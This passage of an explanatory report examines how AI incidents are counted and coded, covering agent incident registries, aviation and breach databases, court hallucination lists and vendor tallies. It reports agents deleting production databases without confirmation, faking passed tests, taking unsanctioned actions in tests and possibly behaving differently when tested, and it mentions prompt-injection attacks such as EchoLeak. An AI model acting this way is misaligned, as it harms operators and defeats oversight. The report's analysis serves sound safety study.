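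The advantages are that the totals add up to 100% and that it is easy to check whether two people coding the same incident agree. But Truong-Le and colleagues study only malicious attacks and deliberately exclude hallucinations and ordinary model errors, so they never have to choose between an attack and a failure, which is the difficult choice here.

The six cases in the table show how much that choice can matter, even when coders agree on every fact. If several labels are allowed, five of the six cases count as attacks, three as agent escalation and two as hallucination. A coder who may use only one label and picks whatever went wrong first gets three escalations, two hallucinations and one attack. A coder who instead picks the one label that describes what happened to the final victim gets five attacks and one hallucination.

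These cases were chosen to be difficult, and an ordinary collection would show a much smaller gap. Still, it is safer to record several labels in the original record, because anyone can later reduce them to one by a stated rule but can't recover a label that the coder left out. The percentages then no longer add up to 100, so a reader who sees that 83% of the six cases were attacks and 50% were escalations needs to know that three were both.

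## How incident reports are collected and coded

To count incidents, someone has to find the reports, decide which of them describe the same event, and label what remains. Kumar and colleagues explain how they did this for the Agent Incident Registry, from the first search to the published percentages. The figures below come from the version of the data they froze on 5 September 2026.

### From 602 candidates to 487 records

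The search covered 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, academic demonstrations, press reports and court records, and produced 602 candidate records. To find duplicates, Kumar and colleagues compared identifiers, sources, quotations, suppliers, dates and titles, and a curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

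Every record has at least one retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation from it. The quotation proves that somebody made a claim, but the claim may still be false. Another 52 leads were set aside because no source could be retrieved. Thirty of the 487 records rest on secondary reporting and are graded medium rather than high confidence.

Each record covers one event, one campaign or one vulnerability, whatever its size. A campaign that spreads hundreds of malicious packages counts as one record, as does a single deleted database. The percentages therefore show the share of records, not of victims.

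Kumar and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from the duplicates about how many incidents the search missed. Ecologists use a similar overlap to estimate fish populations. If they mark 100 fish in a lake, and 20 of the next 100 they catch have marks, the lake probably holds about 100 × 100 / 20 = 500 fish. But this works only if the second catch is independent of the first, and sources of incident reports are not independent. News outlets copy one another and incident databases draw on the news, so they repeat the same famous incidents and miss the ones that companies kept to themselves.

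### Who acted, how it became public, and whether harm was realized

The registry has a separate field for each of these questions. In 380 records the agent itself acted, in 69 the AI system was the target, and in 36 a person acted on its output. In the remaining two records, somebody only got the system to produce a response. Kumar and colleagues flag the classification of 113 records as debatable. Of the records in which the agent acted, 33% involved realized harm. Reassigning the debatable records can lower that share to 27% or raise it to 42%.

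The field for how an event became public has four classes:

| Class | What it covers | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | An attack, or an attempt at one, that somebody observed | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure | An event with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | A flaw or threat in a released product, reported through the usual channels | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | An attack or failure that researchers produced themselves | 86 | 3 |
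| Total | | 487 | 184 |

Of the recorded safety failures, 95% caused actual harm. This is not the chance that an agent's mistake will hurt someone, because people seldom write about near misses, such as an agent almost deleting a database. Attacks that harm nobody are more likely to be reported, because a researcher who finds a way to attack a popular product can publish it.

The classes also use different criteria, since "responsible disclosure" describes how people learned of an event and "safety failure" describes its cause. Kumar and colleagues class the leak of private repositories through Copilot as a responsible disclosure because a security company found and reported it, although the leak needed no attacker. The count of 92 safety failures therefore probably omits some of the registry's attacker-free failures.

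Some of the decisions about harm are also debatable. One of the three research demonstrations with realized harm appears to be Bar Lanyado's test of an invented package name. The registry lists the harm as realized because the package was downloaded and ended up in company repositories. Those are real consequences, but the package was empty, so another coder could reasonably have called it a demonstrated capability. The harm is easier to accept in another demonstration, where researchers found 11,908 working credentials and the affected companies had to replace or revoke keys.

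### Four answers to one question

The share of agent incidents that had no attacker depends on which records are counted. Safety failures, the incidents without an attacker, make up 92 of all 487 records (19%) but 87 of the 184 records with realized harm (47%). The second share is higher because only five of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations involved realized harm.

The answer also depends on what counts as an agent. The registry's totals imply that 44 of the 92 safety failures involve physical machines that run without a generative model, presumably mostly vehicles and robots. A reader interested in language models would leave them out. Kumar and colleagues base most of their analysis on a narrower set of 336 records in which a generative system acted.

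| Records counted | Safety failures among all records | Safety failures among records with realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Whole registry | 92 of 487 (19%) | 87 of 184 (47%) |
| Generative systems that acted | 38 of 336 (11%) | 34 of 81 (42%) |

Vendors could truthfully quote whichever figure suits their product, such as the 11% to sell protection against attacks or the 47% to sell backups. The figures for realized harm are closer to what most people mean by an incident. But they are still shares of the incidents that became public, and a company whose own agent made a mistake may have strong reasons not to disclose it.

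The mix of classes can create what looks like strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous. Among the 336 records, the share with realized harm is 8% for assistants, 8% for systems that need approval for consequential steps, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 records for fully autonomous systems. Among safety failures alone, all four involving assistants did harm, as did 13 of the 16 involving fully autonomous systems.

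Kumar and colleagues reweighted the records in the whole registry so that each level of autonomy had the same mix of classes. The shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, and no longer rose steadily with autonomy. We can't conclude from these records that autonomy is dangerous, though it may well be. Some of the reweighted shares are also unreliable because they depend on a class with only one or two records.

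### What the Wilson interval measures

Of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. Kumar and colleagues give this share a 95% Wilson interval of 20% to 29%, which reflects chance variation alone.

The reasoning starts by supposing that the 336 records are a random sample from a much larger collection, in which the true share is p. The share in the sample, p̂, will usually differ a little from p. The typical size of the difference is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of records. The Wilson interval contains every value of p that satisfies

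|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. In other words, it contains every true share that would make the observed share unsurprising. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

p = [p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 81 out of 336, this is 0.244 ± 0.046, or about 20% to 29%.

A more familiar formula, p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives almost the same answer here but is unreliable when a share is close to zero. For example, only 2 of the 199 responsible disclosures involved realized harm. For that share, the familiar formula gives an interval from −0.4% to 2.4%, even though a share can't be negative. The Wilson interval runs from 0.3% to 3.6%.

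Neither formula can correct for selection bias, because both require a random sample and the registry isn't one. Suppose agents were involved in 2,000 events, half of them harmful. If companies hide most of the harmful ones, the public might learn of 100 harmful events and 400 harmless ones. The harmful share in the public record would then be 20%, with a Wilson interval of 17% to 24%, although the true share is 50%. With ten times as many events and the same disclosure habits, the interval would narrow to between 19% and 21%, making the wrong estimate look more certain.

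Kumar and colleagues calculated a second interval because records from the same website tend to resemble one another. They drew whole websites at random from their list, allowing repeats, recalculated the share, and did this 10,000 times. The resulting interval, 15% to 38%, is about two and a half times as wide as the Wilson interval and better reflects how much the estimate depends on a few sources. But it resamples only the websites they found, so it still doesn't account for events that nobody published.

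### What happens without the largest sources

The share of records with realized harm depends on which sources are included. The largest source of the 336 records is embracethered.com, an independent security research site, which supplied 75. None of those 75 involved realized harm, and excluding them raises the share with realized harm from 24% to 31%.

When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten largest sources, the share of records involving realized harm rose by two-thirds to 40%, or 67 of the remaining 166. Those ten sites had supplied about half of the records but only 14 of the 81 cases of realized harm. The registry's main percentage can therefore change with how much a few prolific researchers publish, even if agents are no more or less dangerous.

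With the big research sites removed, a larger part of the collection comes from other publishers, who have their own reasons for choosing what to report, so the 40% isn't a corrected figure. The test shows only that the share depends heavily on who publishes.

### An audit of a security benchmark

The registry is more useful for finding what existing tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues try this on InjecAgent, a benchmark published by Zhan and colleagues in 2024 that tests whether an agent will follow instructions an attacker has hidden in its tools' results. InjecAgent combines 17 tools with 62 attacks, for 1,054 cases.

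Each case was matched to one of the registry's 12 attack surfaces, the kinds of system or component that an event can involve. InjecAgent covers three of them, with 434 cases for office assistants, 434 for browsing agents and 186 for coding agents. An attacker triggers all 1,054 cases, so a perfect score would not show how an agent behaves when nobody is attacking it, which was true of all 92 safety failures.

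InjecAgent is meant to measure resistance to prompt injection, so the gap shouldn't be counted as a defect in it. The audit covers only one benchmark and can't establish how common the gap is, but it agrees with the earlier review by Chen and colleagues, which found that ten agent security benchmarks mostly measured the success of attacks.

To cover the missing failures, a tester would leave out the attacker and vary the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions or the means of recovery. For example, they could give a coding agent a credential that doesn't work, leave a more powerful one in a nearby file, and watch whether the agent asks before using it. The PocketOS deletion began in a similar way. Testers can imitate cases like this from the registry, but the number of records is a poor guide to how many tests of each kind they need.

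### The limits of the registry

The most serious limit is that nobody knows how many times people ran agents in the period the registry covers, so the number of failures cannot be converted into a rate. Eighty-seven harmful failures without an attacker would be alarming in ten thousand runs but remarkably few in ten billion. Kumar and colleagues state that none of their counts estimates how common failures are, how risky a supplier is, or how well a control works.

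The consistency of the labels is another concern. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person then checked all 487 records. This is a good way to catch slips, but the reviewer could see the existing labels, and people tend to accept a label they are shown unless it is clearly wrong. To test whether a scheme gives reproducible results, two people have to label the same records independently, so that researchers can calculate how often they agree beyond chance. Nobody did this for the registry, so Kumar and colleagues publish no such statistic.

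The records also contain little about safeguards. In 390 of the 487 records (80%), the sources do not establish how any control performed. The rest are skewed toward failures, because the news rarely covers controls that work. The registry therefore can't show whether approval steps or restricted credentials reduce harm. Its field for how much access an agent's tools had is "unknown" in every record.

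Kumar and colleagues searched in English, so they may have missed failures reported only in other languages. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. The company benefits if buyers think agents are risky, whether or not an attacker is involved. Readers can check individual records against the published quotations and sources, but finding incidents that the search missed is much harder.

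### Which of the three failures it can see

The registry's admission rules favour agent escalation because a record must involve a mechanism specific to agents, such as tool use, delegated authority or autonomous control. An agent that deletes a database easily meets this test.

Retrieval leakage can also qualify, because retrieval and AI-specific data handling are on the list of mechanisms. But the registry draws on public disclosures, and a company that finds one employee's salary letter in an answer to another employee will usually deal with it internally. Leaks are more likely to appear in the registry when a researcher finds them in a widely used product.

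Most hallucinations fall outside the registry's admission rules, so a low count in the registry would not show that they are rare. A chatbot that invents a court decision in reply to a lawyer would probably not qualify on that basis alone, because it has used no tool and exercised no authority. Some invented content may appear in the 36 records in which a person acted on an AI system's output, provided that the system also had one of the required mechanisms.

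### What aviation learned about counting reports

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected voluntary reports of aviation incidents in the United States since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others file reports when they think something compromised safety. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, grants them limited immunity from penalties if they report within ten days. NASA runs the system so that the regulator doesn't learn who reported.

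The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) turns reports into records in a similar way to the registry. Two analysts screen every report and group those about the same event, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. In 1993, NASA counted 24,348 separate incidents in 30,303 reports. Fewer than 20% of reports now enter the database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*, and the system passes reports about accidents and crimes to other authorities. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that nobody verifies the details in the reports.

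NASA identified two biases in its statistics. About 96% of the reports came from pilots and only 3% from controllers, so the database contained far more pilot errors than controller errors. Computers at some control centres were also very good at detecting aircraft that had strayed from their altitude or track and come too close to another, so the database received a disproportionate number of reports about those events. The Agent Incident Registry has similar problems, because security researchers publish many of the incidents they find, while incidents such as an accountant receiving the wrong file go unpublished.

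The number of reports is also a poor guide to trends. According to NASA, the system received about 400 a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times more dangerous. The annual number fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the fall doesn't show that flying became safer. The FAA advises that people generally should not use the reports to determine distributions or trends, although the reports can be very effective for identifying hazards.

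The one solid use of the counts is to set a minimum, which is often enough to show that a problem needs attention. Pilots and others reported 29,434 cases from 1987 to 1992 in which an aircraft overshot its assigned altitude, and NASA reasoned that at least that many had occurred. This assumes that the reports are broadly accurate, and the FAA notes that even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence. Subject to the same assumption, the registry supports the claim that at least 87 failures without an attacker have done real harm.

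### What data breaches add

The VERIS Community Database, which the telecoms company Verizon maintains, is a closer parallel because it also relies on public reports. VERIS is a shared vocabulary for describing security incidents. According to Verizon's *Error detecting data visualizations* (2017), staff collect news articles and reports to attorneys general, then code each case.

They choose most cases at random from this pool but deliberately add healthcare breaches and some priority cases. Verizon publishes the make-up of the pool so that users can correct for this. The 2016 pool had 1,996 cases, of which 516 (26%) were in healthcare. If healthcare cases made up half of that year's coded cases, a user could weight them down to 26%.

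Nobody can correct the Agent Incident Registry in this way, because there is no list of all agent failures to compare it with. Verizon's correction has the same limit, since it recovers only the mix of publicly reported breaches. Kumar and colleagues cite the database's warning that legal requirements skew its sources. If the law makes hospitals announce breaches but lets other businesses stay silent, hospitals will look more careless than those businesses. Verizon is similarly cautious about its annual breach report, which uses the same vocabulary. It does not claim that the findings represent all breaches, and it acknowledges that "bias exists".

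A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee a useful report. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit, recorded 3,322 data compromises in 2025, according to Government Technology's *2025 Data Breach Report*. About 70% of the related notices did not explain how the breach happened.

### What public reports leave out

Public reports of AI agent incidents often omit the cause too. Ezell and colleagues divide possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data or system prompt. Contextual factors come from the particular task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled its input, such as overlooking a warning or choosing a bad plan. The term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

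These groups describe different parts of one chain of causes, so an incident can belong to all three. Public reports usually cover the end of the chain. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example from Paeth and colleagues in which the same self-driving vehicle had two accidents, one after unexpected braking and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A database that records only the type of harm and a broad technical cause could give both accidents the same labels.

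Investigators need three kinds of information to do better:

| Information | What it includes | A question it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, retrieved text, written reasoning, actions and the output of filters, with times | Did a hidden instruction or the wrong document reach the model? |
| System documentation | Model and software versions, settings, training methods and a log of changes | Did a recent update introduce the problem? |
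| Tool information | What each tool could do, how the agent gained access to it, its state before and after, and any errors | Did a credential allow more than the task required? |

If this information had been public, it could have answered questions about earlier cases. An activity log might have shown whether Air Canada's chatbot made up its 90-day deadline or repeated a rule that somebody had typed in. Press accounts of the PocketOS case differ on where the agent found its token and what the token allowed, and tool information could have settled both points.

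Change logs are useful because even a developer may not know which of its decisions caused a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues report that the company suspected several changes may have combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial on its own. An outsider with only the model's answers would have had little chance of working this out.

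Much can remain unknown about an attack even after researchers publish it, as with EchoLeak. The public advisories describe how the malicious email worked, but not whether Copilot's model failed to recognise the hidden commands as untrusted or recognised them and complied anyway. The model's written reasoning might help settle this, though Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

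Much of the material about an incident is private, so one proposal separates what belongs in a report from what the developer should keep for investigators. A report could include redacted logs, the exact model version, and a description of each tool. The developer would keep the complete logs and share them on request. For a serious incident, investigators might also need access to the same version of the system to reproduce what happened.

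In 2025 there was no secure, dedicated channel for sharing incident data across organisations. Developers had the best information about their own systems but little incentive to publish it. Regulators can require developers to hand over this information, and the EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But Ezell and colleagues point out that a regulator may lack the technical expertise to analyse what it receives, and the public may never see the result.

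Logs also have to be kept long enough for someone to request them. In 2025, Anthropic by default kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies, and under some customers' agreements it normally kept nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that can make purchases from a user's account. OpenAI discovered only by searching three-month-old records that one of its models had spent a stranger's test tokens. It would probably never have found out if it had deleted those records after 30 days.

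## How often each failure is reported, and why the counts disagree

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues hand-coded 499 publicly reported generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They left out the OECD's monitor because software selects its entries and it defines an incident more broadly. Two of the researchers practised on a random tenth of the incidents, each coded the rest independently, and then discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

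Their codebook has 41 harms and 14 failure modes, the ways a system, its makers or its users cause harm. An incident could have up to two harms and any number of failure modes, so the same incident can count towards several figures.

| What they coded | Number | Share of 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in use | 301 | 60% |
| Malicious use (one kind of failure in use) | 198 | 40% |
| Failures in development and evaluation | 118 | 24% |
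| Hallucination (one kind of development failure) | 56 | 11% |
| Weakness against adversarial prompts (another kind) | 19 | 4% |
| Failures in design, such as collecting data without consent | 112 | 22% |
| Failures in release | 9 | 2% |
| Privacy and security harms | 47 | 9% |
| Disclosure (one kind of privacy harm) | 10 | 2% |

Li and colleagues find that failures in use far outnumber technical ones, mostly because of deepfakes, which account for much of the malicious use. Excluding the malicious cases leaves 103 incidents with a failure in use, fewer than the 118 with a failure in development and evaluation, though some of the 118 may also involve malicious use. The two groups also overlap. When someone files invented court decisions, Li and colleagues record both a hallucination and improper use, because the harm needed both.

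"Malicious use" is also a poor measure of attacks on AI systems. A scammer who clones a chief executive's voice is misusing a working system, not attacking it. The closest category to an attack is weakness against adversarial prompts, with 19 incidents. A better comparison of attacks with hallucinations is therefore 19 to 56, not 198 to 56.

Hallucination accounted for 56 of the 499 incidents, or 11%, but that share depends on what else is in the collection. Only 219 of the incidents involved systems that produce text, where hallucination was common. If all 56 hallucinations came from those systems, they made up 26% of the text incidents.

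The study is much less useful for the other two failures. It treats privacy as a harm rather than a failure mode, and many of its privacy incidents concern developers who scraped the internet for training data. None of the 14 failure modes describes an agent that exceeds its authority. The study first appeared in May 2025, two months before the Replit deletion.

Some of the harms are also partly supposition, because the coders assumed the worst case wherever a report left the actual harm unclear. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded its user to have her dog put down. Nobody knew whether this was the wrong decision, so the coders assumed it was.

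### Intent and yearly totals

The MIT tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it covers 1,600 incidents, about half of which had an intentional cause. The largest group of incidents involves malicious actors, mainly in fraud and scams, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. As in the study of 499, people whose AI system did what they wanted probably caused most of the intentional incidents.

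The share of incidents classed as intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share that the MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell. AI systems may not have failed less often, because the number of technical failures can rise even as their share falls. If technical failures make up 60 of 100 incidents in one year and 120 of 360 a few years later, their share has fallen from 60% to 33% but their number has doubled.

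The split by intent is probably one of the tracker's more reliable figures. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts classified ten incidents separately and then agreed on an answer for each. All eight language models tested matched the agreed answers on cause, which includes intent, more often than the two experts had matched each other. The experts agreed only slightly on how severe the harms were, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But ten incidents is a very small sample, and the larger validation study is still to come.

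The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. TechRound cites a Cybernews analysis that counted 346 incidents for 2025 in the same database, 179 of them deepfakes. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the database keeps changing its totals for past years, so the two counts may both have been correct when they were made.

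Trends are even harder to read from the database's numbering. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counts 148 new incident numbers from May to July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months. But the editors assign a number when they add an incident, which may be long after it happened, so the 36% increase partly reflects how many incidents they processed.

### Why courts are good at recording hallucinations

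Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a list of court and tribunal decisions about invented material. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content, usually a fake citation. He also includes a few in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved, and describes this as a judgement call.

Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, reported that the list had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, put the total at more than 2,000 in mid-November.

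Courts catch hallucinations unusually well because legal citations are easy to check and opposing lawyers gain by finding fake ones. The judge may then describe the problem in a public written decision. Someone who asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps has no opponent checking the answer and no judge to report an error publicly.

Courts sometimes compensate lawyers for checking citations. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in New York in which 14 of the 60 decisions cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyer kept filing false citations after warnings, and his client lost by default in February 2026. In October the judge awarded $38,877.59 to the attorney who had reported the problem.

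Vaquill AI counts 885 US cases involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' cases are flagged for a professional sanction, so the total of 2,184 doesn't measure how many lawyers were careless or how many sanctions were imposed. The list is also a poor guide to which AI product hallucinates most, because the record doesn't name the tool in about four-fifths of the lawyers' cases.

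eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) argued that the rise was real and not just the result of better detection. If people had simply become better at spotting fakes, it asked, why weren't they finding many more from 2023 and 2024? This argument is weaker than it looks. Lawyers and judges check the brief in front of them, and almost nobody has a reason to go back through closed cases. Better detection would therefore produce mostly new cases, as a real rise would.

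The list's growth also stopped accelerating after that article appeared.

| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The pace is consistent with Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, which reports five or six cases a day by December. The later plateau could mean that the number of fake citations has levelled off, but it could equally mean that one researcher can add only so many cases a day, or that judges have stopped writing about every one.

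Counting cases by decision date gives a different impression. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* reports 574 US cases from the same database in the first half of 2026, against 526 in all of 2025. Both accounts can be right because so many of the 2025 cases came late in the year.

Nobody knows how many filings with invented citations went unchallenged, so even this list is only a minimum. Other trackers use different criteria. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October 2026 by counting suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

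### Why leaks rarely enter the count

A leak is much harder to notice than a fake citation. If an assistant shows an employee a colleague's salary letter, the colleague isn't part of the conversation and won't find anything missing. The employee may assume he was allowed to read it, or may prefer not to mention it. The company may not find out unless somebody checks the retrieval logs.

If the company does find out, it may have to tell a regulator, but it has little reason to tell a journalist, and most public incident databases depend on journalists.

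The ten disclosures among the 499 incidents are therefore weak evidence that retrieval leakage is rare. They may include no retrieval leaks, since "disclosure" also covers other ways of revealing personal information.

Security companies often fill the gap with scans that count exposed files. Lasso's count of 20,580 repositories in Bing's cache is one example. Such scans measure opportunities for a leak. Suppose a company has 5,000 sensitive files in folders that everyone can open. In a year, employees' questions might bring up 40 of them, and 25 of those might go to people who needed them for their work. The scan would count 5,000 exposed files, but only 15 would have leaked.

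The count of 5,000 is still useful, because the company can fix the folders before the assistant leaks their contents in an answer. But the count would be the same if the company had no assistant.

### Damage by agents

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) is the most detailed vendor count of harm caused by AI agents. It started with 7,246 publicly reported incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, and its sources included the AI Incident Database, the OECD's trackers and discussion threads. Claude Opus 4.7 cleaned and grouped the records, and people reviewed them, leaving 344 incidents that were verified and relevant to businesses.

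The headline number is 188 cases with "no attacker involved", but the text describes these more narrowly, as cases in which an autonomous AI system directly harmed a company's production systems (the ones its business runs on) with no attacker. An agent that wiped a developer's test machine by mistake would not be among the 188, so the other 156 cases could include many more without an attacker. The 55% (188 of 344) is therefore not the share of agent incidents that were accidents.

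The figures don't add up either. Halamish and Tokarev sort the incidents into three categories:

- 59 cases of poor access control, bypassed safeguards or escalated privileges;
- 22 cases of exposed data or secrets;
- 137 cases of real-world damage, such as deleted data or lost money.

The category counts total 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Perhaps a case can belong to two categories, but the paper does not say so. Its chart shows 10 cases of financial harm, while the text beside the chart gives 19.

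"Verified" also covers a wide range of evidence. One case is a user's complaint on GitHub that Claude Code had moved about 1,446 USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, between two of the user's own wallets. Another is a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. In one of the data exposures, a Sears customer-service chatbot made 3.7 million records accessible through a public database or interface. That exposure was serious, but it seems to have come from badly configured storage, not from an agent that went beyond its instructions.

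Halamish and Tokarev found that 65 of the 137 cases of damage involved deleted data or destroyed code. In almost all of those, a coding agent could run destructive commands without anyone confirming them, as happened at Replit and PocketOS. A confirmation step is easy to add. But a deleted database is also one of the hardest agent failures to overlook. They found only 23 cases in which an agent quietly corrupted something, for example by faking a passed test, and they acknowledge that failures that leave no trace are almost certainly undercounted.

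Cyera's researchers are less careful about the trend. They found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a jump from December, which they attribute to companies letting agents act unattended. But in those months more people also began to use coding agents, and more people knew where to complain about them. Without knowing how much agents were used, we can't tell from the jump whether each agent became more dangerous. Cyera also has a commercial interest in showing a steep rise, because it sells products to control AI agents.

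### A count with a denominator

Tests can provide a failure rate, which these collections lack. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 122 test runs. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs, so 8% of runs contained at least one. Counting actions instead gives about 16 per 100 runs. Both figures are correct, but the second makes failure look about twice as common because some runs contained more than one unsanctioned action.

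The 8% is imprecise because there were so few runs, and its 95% Wilson interval is 5% to 14%. If several runs repeated the same task, the uncertainty is larger, because an agent that misbehaves once on a task may well do so again.

An agent that takes unsanctioned actions in 8% of tests may do so far less often in ordinary work. Testers choose the task, the tools and the permissions, and they have good reason to choose situations in which something could go wrong. Most ordinary work may never put an agent in such a situation. Suppose one ordinary session in 200 does, and the agent then misbehaves 8% of the time. A company that runs 10,000 sessions a day would see about four with an unsanctioned action, rather than 800.

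The test could also make agents look better than they are. Real sessions may last longer and give agents access to more credentials, and an agent that recognizes a test may behave differently. The 122 runs are most useful for comparing models. If a new model misbehaves in 2 runs instead of 10 on the same tasks under the same conditions, its behavior is probably better.

### Counting different things

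The figures range from ten disclosures to thousands of court cases, largely because the people counting chose different units. Charlotin counts decisions, while LawDistrict counted separate errors and found 3,609, according to Legal Reader. *Mata v. Avianca* is one case on Charlotin's list, but his entry for it lists 18 errors: ten fabricated decisions, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. At Sears, a single incident exposed 3.7 million records.

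Definitions and sources affect the counts just as much. The OECD's monitor found more than 300 incidents and hazards a month in early 2026, with a peak of 435, according to Help Net Security. That is nearly as many in a month as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The monitor is automated and also counts hazards, while human editors review what enters the database.

Two studies of similar material can also disagree on who is harmed. Li and colleagues found that most incidents harmed people who had not used the system. They contrast this with Velázquez and colleagues' study of 639 incidents, in which the vast majority harmed the user and most harms were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, since the earlier study covered all kinds of AI. That is plausible because the victim of a deepfake is rarely the person who made it. But Velázquez and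 colleagues also used a language model to classify the incidents, and they used different categories, so differences in method may explain part of the gap.

Press attention also affects the counts. Booth (2026) describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports, so an incident that doesn't interest journalists is unlikely to be included. Li and colleagues suspect that sensational or familiar subjects, such as deepfake impersonations, are over-reported. They expect under-reporting of problems that companies find in their own testing and of staff secretly using AI at work without permission. The OECD notes that AI incidents have received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, which is some evidence that incident reports have risen partly because more is being written about AI.

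AI use has grown too, although good figures are scarce. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase alone is far too small to explain the rise in US cases involving lawyers from 207 in 2025 to 361 by October 2026. But the survey measured whether associates used AI, not how often, so it would have missed any increase in use among those who already used it.

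### Harm that is too slow or scattered to report

Reporting rules can miss harm even when everyone follows them. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined the criteria for deciding when an AI incident is serious enough to pass on to the authorities. It identified several weaknesses in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, two of which matter especially for counting.

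First, these laws assess incidents one at a time. Suppose an official chatbot tells 100,000 people the wrong deadline, and each of them pays a £20 penalty. The total is £2 million, but no single case looks worth reporting. Gomez and colleagues give the real example of Grok, which at its peak generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might rate as moderately severe, but together they were far worse. EU rules on technology failures at financial firms already address this problem by requiring firms to add up related incidents with the same root cause.

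The second weakness is that the laws are written for events with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but this did not happen on any particular day. Li and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC have the same weakness, because both define an incident as a single event.

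Hallucination is the failure most likely to go uncounted because of both gaps, since a slightly wrong answer given to many people does scattered damage. An accidental leak to one reader at a time could also go uncounted. The deletion of a production database is a sudden event with an obvious victim, so it fits the rules much better.

Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate of continuing harm and raising an alarm when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. This is sensible, but it requires knowing the normal rate first. Because they chose the ten incidents themselves and analyzed them with their own framework, they can explain how a rule misses harm but not how much harm existing laws have missed.

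### Is hallucination under 10% of incidents?

Hallucination's share of incidents depends on what else is in the collection. The vendor ChatSee claims that hallucination accounts for less than 10% of its 10,000 incidents. Li and colleagues' study of 499 gives a similar 11%, but deepfakes lower that share, and among text systems alone it could be as high as 26%. On Charlotin's list the share is close to 100%, because hallucination is what he collects.

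The claim also depends on how ChatSee labels its incidents. Suppose 900 of the 10,000 have the label "hallucination", and another 1,500 have labels such as "wrong policy" or "failed task" even though the system also made something up. Hallucination would then account for 9% of incidents if each can have only one label, but 24% if each can have several.

Even if ChatSee is right that only nine percent of the 10,000 incidents were hallucinations, that is still 900, far more than the 56 that Li and colleagues found. To know how often a chatbot will mislead customers, a buyer needs to know how many conversations produced those 10,000 incidents and whether anyone checked the conversations that drew no complaint.

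### How reports can double while systems improve

The number of reports is the product of three things:

reports = uses × failures per use × share of failures reported

Suppose that in one year people use an assistant 10 million times, it fails once in 1,000 uses, and 1% of the failures get reported. That makes 100 reports. If there are 200 the next year, the number of uses, the failure rate or the share of failures reported could have doubled, or some combination of them could have changed.

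| | Uses | Failure rate | Failures | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
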